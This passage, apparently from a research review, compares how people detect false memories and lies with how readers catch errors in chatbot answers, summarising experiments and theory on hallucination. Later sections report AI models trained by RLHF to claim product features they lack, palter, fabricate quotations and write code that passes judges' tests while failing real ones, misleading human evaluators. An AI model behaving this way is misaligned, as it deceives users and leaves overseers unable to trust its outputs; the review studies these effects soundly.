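The last row is the strangest, because most jurors believed in an event that the speaker neither remembered nor believed in. They may have been trusting the interviewer, who introduced the episode as a fact ("this was the time that you got lost"). They also didn't need a vivid story. Even when speakers claimed to remember the event, jurors rated the extracts at only 39 out of 100 for clarity and 42 for detail.

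These figures can't go in the earlier table because Murphy and colleagues published results only for the false event. The jurors may have believed the true events far more often, or hardly more often. The study shows that unwarned readers will often accept a false account, but not whether they can distinguish it from a true one.

### What listeners look for

Marcia Johnson, whose theory describes how people check their own memories, also studied how they judge other people's. Her first paper on this was *Reality monitoring judgments of other people's memories* (Johnson and Suengas, 1989), and *Interpersonal Reality Monitoring* (Johnson, Bush and Mitchell) followed in 1998. In the 1998 study, readers were more inclined to believe accounts with more perceptual and emotional detail. Relying on detail is sensible on average, but it fails when a false memory is also detailed.

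John Dean, a White House lawyer, testified against President Nixon in 1973. He recalled conversations in such detail that some reporters called him a human tape recorder. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared his testimony with the White House tapes and found that Dean was right about the cover-up but got many of the conversations wrong. Neisser did not think Dean was lying about them.

Listeners also trust confidence. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, cites a telephone survey of 1,838 Americans in which 37% agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant, and 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera. None of the 73 memory experts in a comparison group agreed with either statement. Courts in England and Wales generally assume that jurors can assess a witness's memory because they have memories of their own. Helm replies that people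 know from experience that they remember badly when they are drunk or the light is poor, but they seldom notice when a memory has changed afterwards. This gives them little chance to learn what a false memory sounds like.

In an experiment with 411 mock jurors, Helm found that a detailed explanation of false memory changed what they knew, and how they applied it to a case, more than a brief warning did. But jurors who learn how easily memories go wrong may simply become warier of every witness, without getting better at picking out false memories. Even the more specific hints in Schooler and colleagues' experiments had only a small effect.

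### How well people catch liars

There is far more research on detecting lies than on detecting false memories. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers and other documents, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, and judges decide who is lying without special equipment or background information. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

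Those rates give a d′ of about 0.20 and an AUC of about 0.56, lower than most of the figures for false memories. The difference is weak evidence that lies are harder to detect, because the two sets of experiments used very different materials and the false-memory figures come from a handful of studies. The rates also show a truth bias, since the judges would have called 57% of the statements true if half had been lies.

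The weakness of the cues to lying helps explain why people did so badly in Bond and DePaulo's figures. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) gathered findings on 158 possible cues, many of which had little or no relation to lying. The typical cue separated liars from truth-tellers by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a judge who relied on one cue of that strength would have an AUC of only 0.53. Eye contact, which people worldwide associate with honesty, was practically useless. Some cues were more useful. Liars gave fewer details, told less plausible stories, and were less likely to correct themselves or admit that they had forgotten something.

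Maria Hartwig and Bond then used the lens model to find out whether judges were choosing the wrong cues or had only weak ones to choose from. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), they concluded that weak cues were mainly to blame. People say they look for shifty eyes, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their actual judgments (−0.15). They were much more influenced by whether a speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent. The cues that moved judgments were similar to the cues that went with lying (a high G in the lens model), but the cues predicted lying poorly (a low Rₑ). Hartwig and Bond therefore thought that making liars behave differently, for example through questioning that exposes them, would help more than teaching judges about cues.

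Bruno Verschuere and colleagues challenged the view that people are poor at detecting lies in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023). Across nine studies, people judged handwritten statements, transcripts, videos or live interviews. Those who could use any cue did no better than chance. Those who had to rely only on the account's level of detail classified 59% to 79% of the statements correctly, depending on the study.

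This is surprising if people already weigh the cues about right. They may apply their judgment inconsistently, paying attention to detail in one statement and to tone of voice in the next. Following a single rule would make them more consistent, which would raise Rₛ in the lens model. Or detail may have been an unusually good cue in these statements, in which case the rule would do less well elsewhere. A liar who knew about the rule could also defeat it by adding detail. Verschuere and colleagues tested the rule on lies, not on honest mistakes.

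### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, set out in a 2014 paper of that name, offers an explanation for the truth bias. He argues that people normally accept a statement without considering whether it is true. They start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, suspicious behaviour, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. This default makes people easy to deceive, but Levine thinks it is a good policy because most people are honest most of the time.

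If only 10% of statements were lies, Bond and DePaulo's judges would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Levine expects experiments to underestimate how trusting people are, because asking "Is this a lie?" makes people more suspicious than they ordinarily are.

Chris Street disagrees that belief is the default. In his view, people lean towards belief because they know from experience that most statements are true and they lack better evidence. If they had reason to expect lies, they would lean towards disbelief. The two theories make similar predictions about someone listening to a friend, but different ones about a listener who knows that a source is often wrong. Street's theory predicts that she should become sceptical as soon as she learns this, while Levine's predicts that she may still accept individual statements unless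 something about them makes her stop and think.

Levine's list of prompts is also useful for thinking about false memories. Someone who sincerely misremembers usually has no motive to deceive and doesn't behave like a person with something to hide, so two of the prompts are missing. The story may still be incoherent or conflict with what the listener knows, or a third person may contradict it. Listeners can find incoherence in the account itself, but the other two prompts depend on outside information, which is also how people tend to discover lies in everyday life.

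### Why a sincere speaker may not sound like a liar

Researchers who study lies have looked for signs of fear or guilt, of the effort to invent a story while holding back the true one, and of attempts to appear honest. A speaker who sincerely misremembers may show none of these signs.

Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events*, tested whether a checklist designed to catch lies would also catch false memories. Psychologists had developed the checklist to assess children's reports of sexual abuse. Raters score an account on up to 18 features, such as coherence and detail, and treat a high total as evidence that the account is true. A review of the first 37 studies found that true accounts had more of these features than false ones in 92% of the studies, but nearly all of the false accounts were lies rather than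 false memories.

In their first experiment, two raters who had used the checklist in real legal cases scored transcripts from an earlier study, in which students had described a true childhood event and a false one about putting a slimy toy in their teacher's desk. Seven students had pictured the prank without quite remembering it, and their accounts of it averaged 7.9 points out of 32, against 12.5 for their true events. The 21 students with a full false memory averaged 12.8 for the prank and 13.6 for the true event, a difference small enough to be chance. The checklist was therefore better at separating true events from false ones when students hadn't really formed a false memory. The raters' agreement on individual criteria was low, but their total scores were closely correlated.

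The second experiment is more informative because it included lies. Students did 23 short tasks, such as sticking pins in a small scarecrow. A week later, an interviewer asked them each to describe three tasks in detail. They had done the first task. They had not done the second, but the interviewer claimed to have seen them do it on video. They had not done the third either, and the interviewer asked them to pretend they had. Of the 76 students, 19 said they remembered doing the second task and gave details. These are their average scores on three of the criteria, each scored from 0 to 2.

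| Criterion | True | Suggested | Made up on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical and coherent | 1.55 | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| Detailed | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Admits gaps in memory | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

Admitting to forgetting counts as a sign of truth on the checklist, and DePaulo and colleagues also found that liars do it less. In this experiment, the students admitted the most gaps when they were sincerely mistaken and the fewest when they were making things up, though only the difference between these two was statistically significant. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues point out that someone with a false memory has no reason to hide its weaknesses. A listener who treated admitted gaps as a sign of honesty would be right to think the mistaken students were honest, but wrong to infer that the event had happened.

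Coherence shows the opposite pattern, since the invented accounts were as logical as the true ones and the suggested ones were noticeably less so. Among all 51 students who gave at least some details of the suggested task, invented accounts averaged 363 words, true ones 405 and suggested ones 428. A short account was therefore a weak sign of invention, but it gave no reason to suspect a false memory.

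The students always described the invented task last, after practising on the others, and faced no consequences if they were unconvincing, so a suspect lying to the police might sound quite different. The 19 students' true, suggested and invented accounts didn't differ reliably on the total score, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Verschuere and colleagues' rule might work for some false memories as well as for lies, because the raters gave the 19 students' suggested accounts lower scores for detail than their true ones. But Porter and colleagues found in 1999 that suggested accounts contained as many details as true ones, though they were less coherent. The differences may also shrink with repetition. In a study of first graders that Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues describe, six of the criteria separated true from suggested accounts in the first interview,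 but only four did in the fifth.

### What the evidence can support

Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, review attempts to separate true memories from suggested details by people's confidence, response times and the qualities of their descriptions, and conclude that none of these measures succeeds. This is compatible with the differences that Schooler and colleagues found, because a feature can be more common in false accounts and still leave a listener unsure about the one she is hearing, as with the eight hedged descriptions on each side. Bernstein and Loftus, in *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False*, also distinguish between groups of memories and a particular memory. They think it may be virtually impossible to judge a particular memory reliably without independent corroboration.

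The experiments with observers fit that view, but there are very few. Schooler and colleagues had 96 judges. Shaw had 206, but they all judged the same eight speakers, so one or two unusually convincing people could change the result a good deal. Shaw described Campbell and Porter's study as perhaps the only earlier one to ask observers to judge true and false emotional memories on video. An AUC of around 0.6 is a reasonable estimate of how well people detect sincere false memories from the account alone, but it is much less certain than the 0.56 for lies.

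## The view that the human findings carry over to AI text

If the human findings carry over, readers should catch AI errors about as poorly as listeners catch false memories. Readers judge a chatbot's answer with the same habits they use to judge what people tell them, and its fabrications resemble the false accounts they already believe.

### The case for carry-over

Jeff Hancock, who studies deception at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) that "people are generally bad at detecting deception because we are trust-default", and he and his collaborators looked for parallels in how people read AI text. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) add Johnson's source-monitoring theory. They argue that readers have no verified information about a text's source, so they judge where it came from by its detail and fluency, which the paper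 calls the "Fluency Trap". Neither argument depends on the author being human. A reader who believes people by default will presumably believe a chatbot too, since it doesn't seem nervous and has no obvious motive to lie.

Other writers compare the errors in AI text with human ones. Smith and colleagues write that chatbots, "like the unmitigated, confabulating left hemisphere, may confidently produce false information". The comparison fits P.S., whose speaking left hemisphere explained the shovel without having seen the snow. De Boer and colleagues point to errors that people and chatbots share. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Leading questions also mislead both. A witness may falsely remember broken glass when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other, and a chatbot may invent a mechanism when asked why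 vaccines cause autism.

Some measured evidence supports the resemblance. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, analysed collections of model outputs already labelled as accurate or fabricated. The fabricated ones read more like stories and were more coherent. In that respect they resemble MG's ordinary tale about a friend in hospital, which the radiologist believed, but not the suggested memories in Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues' experiment, which were less coherent than true ones.

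None of this work on resemblance tested readers. Smith and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could supply a chatbot with context and sense, as the right hemisphere does for the left. But if the human findings carry over, a supervisor who has only the text will miss many of the errors she is meant to catch. De Boer and colleagues describe their parallels as "provisional and model-dependent", so a resemblance that holds for one generation of chatbots may not hold for the next.

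### What the view predicts

| Prediction for readers of AI text | Human finding behind it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance | AUC of about 0.6 for false memories | An AUC well above 0.7 |
| Confident or longer text raises belief but not discrimination | Jurors trust confident, detailed witnesses | Belief rises mainly when the answer is right |
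| Small, plausible errors get past them | MG's radiologist suspected nothing | They catch small errors as often as wild ones |
| Hints help modestly | Hints raised the AUC for the yield sign from 0.59 to 0.66 | Hints make most errors easy to spot |

Some engineers already assume that the prediction about plausible errors is correct. Farquhar and colleagues present their automatic detector as a way to find fabrications "that people might otherwise find plausible". The experiments below mostly test the other three predictions.

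### Judging a chatbot's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closest to repeating the false-memory experiments with AI text. In its two main experiments, 301 American adults each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, which GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered. The rest saw trivia questions and were told not to look anything up. GPT-4o mini answered the trivia questions, although the paper credits the larger GPT-4o.

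The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to the option it picked, relative to the other three. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
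|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers of default explanations (Experiment 1) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal confidence (Experiment 2) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Readers, default explanations reworded to match (Experiment 3) | 0.68 | 0.69 | Not tested |

The 122 people in Experiment 1 read the models' default explanations. They did slightly better than chance, as the carry-over view predicts, and much worse than the models' own confidence scores.

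People were also too trusting. Steyvers and colleagues grouped people's estimates by size and compared the average estimate in each group with the share of answers that were right. The typical gap was 26 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 29 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated accuracy. The gaps for the models' internal confidence were 10 and 15 points. This looks like truth bias, but the choice of questions exaggerates it. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full set right but only 55% of the selected questions, so someone who knew its normal record would have looked about 8 points too trusting, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

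### Why similar numbers may have different causes

People who judged descriptions of the yield sign had an AUC of about 0.63, close to the 0.59 to 0.60 for readers of chatbot answers. The two results are less comparable than they look. The yield-sign figure was converted from pooled true-or-false decisions, while Steyvers and colleagues calculated an AUC from each person's ratings. More importantly, the yield-sign judges had only the description to go on, whereas someone reading a trivia answer may know that it is wrong.

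It takes very little knowledge to produce an AUC of 0.6. Suppose a reader knows a share k of the answers for certain, and rates every other answer at 50% without paying any attention to its wording. Given one right and one wrong answer, she ranks them correctly if she knows either. If she knows neither, which happens with probability (1 − k)², the ratings tie and count half. So

AUC = 1 − ½(1 − k)²

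If she knows one answer in ten, her AUC is 0.595. Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people without specialist knowledge get about 35% of similar multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who knew 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get about 35% right, and her AUC by this formula would be 0.62.

Participants' knowledge could therefore account for the whole result. Some evidence against this is that people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.58 for other participants, a difference that could easily be chance. But self-ratings are a crude measure, and a few known answers per person would be enough to produce the result. If knowledge is the cause, the prediction from the human research was roughly right, but for the wrong reason, and readers would do worse on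 questions where they know nothing.

### How confidence and length affect belief

In Experiment 2, 179 new participants read explanations that varied in confidence and length. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", and the explanation began with a statement of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Some participants saw a long explanation, some a short one, and some only the answer and the statement of confidence.

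People believed answers least when the wording was "not sure" and most when it was "sure", and longer explanations raised their belief further. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' analysis suggests this difference is not real. The carry-over view predicts this pattern. Both AUCs are low, which makes sense because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right.

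Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the trials on which the two already matched, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. On those trials, the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Nobody had used a chatbot that worded all its answers this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels to get the best results from the same data. But with GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all possible cut-offs was 0.65, higher than the 0.59 for default explanations.

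Prompting a model to sound unsure could also change the content of the explanation. One short "not sure" version of the carts answer ended by naming a different option as correct. Experiment 3, with 81 participants, reduced this problem by having the models reword their default explanations, and the results were similar.

In lens-model terms, the matched wording gave readers a more valid cue, and they used it without training. This fits Hartwig and Bond's findings on lies and supports the idea that readers' habits carry over, but it also means that readers' success depends on how a particular chatbot words its answers. Even ideal wording would have limits, because models' own confidence signals are imperfect. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), these signals typically have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. At an AUC of 0.71,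 a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold about half of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't raise their own scores, since a reader who suspects an answer is wrong still has to know the right one. In the multiple-choice groups, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they gave the same one. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%. When they chose a different answer from a model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

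A confident tone can also discourage people from looking for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39%, compared with neutral wording. This analysis included both sound and flawed explanations, so people may have become less inclined to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Their trust in the system and their agreement with its verdict, which were closely correlated (0.82), hardly changed, perhaps because people already have opinions about moral questions. This result fits poorly with the prediction that confidence raises belief.

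### Why detail impresses people

Trusting detail is sensible when the speaker is human. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people described pictures on subjects such as basketball and famous authors, and took a quiz on each subject. Another 160 people then compared descriptions by two of them and guessed which one had scored higher on the quiz. They were right 65% of the time with one description from each person and 74% of the time with twelve, close to the 79% that someone could achieve by seeing half of the quiz results.

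Specific information distinguished the better-informed writers. Those who scored above 90% on the quiz made about three times as many specific statements per description as those who scored below 50%. Only 14% of the specific statements were false, so a judge who was impressed by detail would seldom be misled.

The habit failed when the details were false. One writer said a picture of Stephen King showed the author of *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote. Judges who knew little about a subject tended to count false details in a writer's favour, much as they did true ones. Only the more knowledgeable judges marked writers down for false details, and even they did so only partly.

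Bower and colleagues suspect that fluency and detail will mislead people who read AI text, but they didn't test this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless cites their study for the claim that people may have trouble spotting a chatbot's errors outside their own field. The claim is plausible, but it assumes that findings about human writers carry over to AI text. The judges in the study were rating people, and someone who can tell which of two writers knows more about basketball may still not know which of their statements is false.

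### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini date from 2022 to 2024 and are now obsolete. Later models make fewer errors on questions like these, and many produce a "reasoning trace", a long stretch of working, before the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such traces help readers, using answers from DeepSeek R1, a model released in 2025. The participants were high school graduates in five groups of 25. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

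| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |

These d′ values correspond to AUCs between 0.54 and 0.66, so discrimination is still weak with a newer model, as predicted. The low figure for people who saw only the answer is also to be expected if they had little knowledge to draw on and no explanation to read.

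In Palod and colleagues' experiments, people who read the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Their discrimination was at least as good as that of people who read arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improve discrimination. However, each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgments, and none of the differences in d′ is large enough to rule out chance. The arguments for and against were the closest thing in these experiments to a hint about what might be wrong, and they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points.

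Conversation doesn't seem to help readers catch errors much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they trusted the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. Arguing for the correct answer gave the model an advantage only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

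This agrees with the carry-over view, except that a model told to defend a wrong answer is closer to a liar than to someone who misremembers. The same problem affects *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), in which people answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20%, but they stayed as confident as before. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this, since nothing had made them suspicious.

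In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had a human adviser instead of an AI one. Participants trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%, which complicates the idea that readers treat a chatbot as they would a person. If people are generally more inclined to believe a machine, research on human speakers will underestimate how many AI errors they accept, even if they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones in both cases. But the human advisers were other participants, who may just have argued less well than GPT-4.5.

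### Recognising a machine author

People who argue for carry-over often cite studies in which readers fail to recognise AI writing. In the best known, *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked people whether a person or an AI had written profiles like those on dating, lodging and freelance work sites. According to Stanford HAI, participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Their answers tended to agree, so they weren't guessing at random. They took good grammar, the word "I", mentions of family and an informal tone as signs of a human writer, but these signs were misleading.

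Later results vary. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by AI. The participants' accuracy was about 59%, compared with 88% for two automatic detectors, and practice made almost no difference.

In both studies, readers relied on style when they had little else to judge by, which is consistent with the carry-over view. But neither study measured whether readers notice errors. Spotting a false statement in a profile would not have improved a participant's score in Jakesch and colleagues' study.

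In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of short news texts, rating on separate scales whether a human or a machine had written each text and whether the news was legitimate or fake. They gave human and machine texts almost the same authorship ratings. This comparison is weaker than the number of judgments suggests, because about 98% of the texts came from machines. If people judged all the texts equally often, only about 46 judgments concerned human writing.

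The scale for fake news does not measure how well people catch a chatbot's accidental errors, which is the evidence the carry-over view requires. Loth and colleagues checked the AI texts for factual consistency and tried to remove such errors, so that noticing a model's mistakes wouldn't be confused with reacting to its style. The fake stories were ones the researchers had made or collected as fakes.

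## The view that an AI's wording says little about its accuracy

People with a weak memory often show it without meaning to. The students who knew the yield sign only from a misleading question hedged more than those who had seen it, and fewer of them described how it looked, probably because they had no image to describe. Hedging and thin detail were weak but useful cues because the strength of a memory affected how people described it. On the second view, a chatbot's wording has no similar link to its accuracy. A model can write vivid detail in an assured tone whether or not it has the fact, so readers who judge by tone and detail are using cues that no longer work.

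In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title, one dated 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, another 2005 at Harvard and the third 2007 at MIT. None had the right title or year. A person who half remembered the birthday might have said "sometime in autumn", which would have been vaguer but true.

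On this view, readers do badly because the cues are weak (a low Rₑ in the lens model), not because they weigh the cues poorly. Some cues that seem to signal accuracy may even signal error, as coherence did in the fabricated outputs that Sui and colleagues analysed. The carry-over view also predicts that readers will do badly, so low scores alone can't decide between the two. The second view also predicts that a cue's usefulness will depend on the AI model and how its developers trained it.

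### Why models guess

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers make it more useful, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests score highly. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces fabrications and that post-training fails to remove them.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a judge who has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as this judge, by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

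share of errors written ≥ 2 × share of statements missorted − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the training text passes the judge's threshold and how often the model's own text does. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates, and δ is usually small because pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the model can only guess which birthdays are right, it missorts half the statements, and nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

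The error rate can be estimated more concretely for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This rests on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2023) published an earlier version of the bound, which holds even under ideal conditions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

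The proof is about errors rather than style, but it suggests why the style doesn't change when the model is wrong. The training text contains many sentences giving famous people's birthdays, from which the model learns the form. It can then write the same kind of sentence about someone whose birthday isn't in that text. A student describing a sign she hadn't seen had no such set of descriptions to draw on.

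Fabrication is not inevitable after pretraining. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never fabricate. But the tests that developers compete on discourage admitting ignorance. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer containing fabrications.

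Human ratings can also teach a chatbot to sound assured. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters prefer assured answers, the chatbot learns to give them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that human ratings in the data used for this training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that chatbots are "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines, because their makers optimise for things like speed and user satisfaction.

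Post-training can also hide a signal of accuracy that a model had after pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterwards.

### Is the text indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without looking at training data. In his essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, from the bullshitter, who misrepresents his purpose. Language Log quotes this passage in a post about *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 article by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. The article argues that chatbots cannot be concerned with truth and that their designers built them to produce text that seems concerned with it. On this account, even a chatbot's true statements are bullshit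 because the same indifference to truth produced them, so a reader could hardly expect the wording to show which statements are false.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, replies that the argument misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. A simpler objection, for detecting errors, is that a cue is valid if it correlates with truth, whatever produced it. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even though the thermometer has no concern for the truth. Researchers would have to measure whether a chatbot's wording depends on the facts in the same way.

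Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure it. Their "Bullshit Index" compares what a model claims with the probability it gives to the same statement when asked a multiple-choice question:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement. A model whose claims follow its probabilities scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims reverse them. A model that asserts the same things whatever its probabilities scores near 1.

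They applied the index to small models acting as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They varied what the assistant knew about a feature the shopper wanted and recorded how often it said the product had that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a 2024 model.

| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
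|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before this training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it; afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. The index rose by 0.285, although the model's multiple-choice answers suggested it was not much more confused about the facts. This is evidence against the strong philosophical claim, because a model that was indifferent to truth by nature could not have become much more so. It supports the more modest claim that some training makes a model's statements a worse guide to what it has been told.

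Liang and colleagues also had people look for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people barely agreed about which answers contained them. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18. Paltering did the most harm to shoppers' decisions after RLHF, and checking each sentence for falsehoods would have missed it.

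### Training that made wrong answers harder to catch

The best-known experiment on RLHF and human judges is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which.

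Thirty-five people recruited online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

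| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After | All judgments that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rise in total mistakes means that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater trust alone could have led them to approve more wrong answers, but it would not have raised the total much. The models' accuracy barely changed, so people would also have approved about as many additional correct answers. With the task-specific reward, they made more mistakes than they would have by flipping a coin.

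Training had changed the wrong answers in ways that defeated the judges' usual methods of checking them. The original story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, whereas the trained one kept its argument consistent. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model fabricated quotations full of statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Programs written after training were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the task's own tests, while the original model's program, whose failure was easy to spot, passed 58.3%.

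In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training software cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a correct answer, so the model learned to be persuasive.

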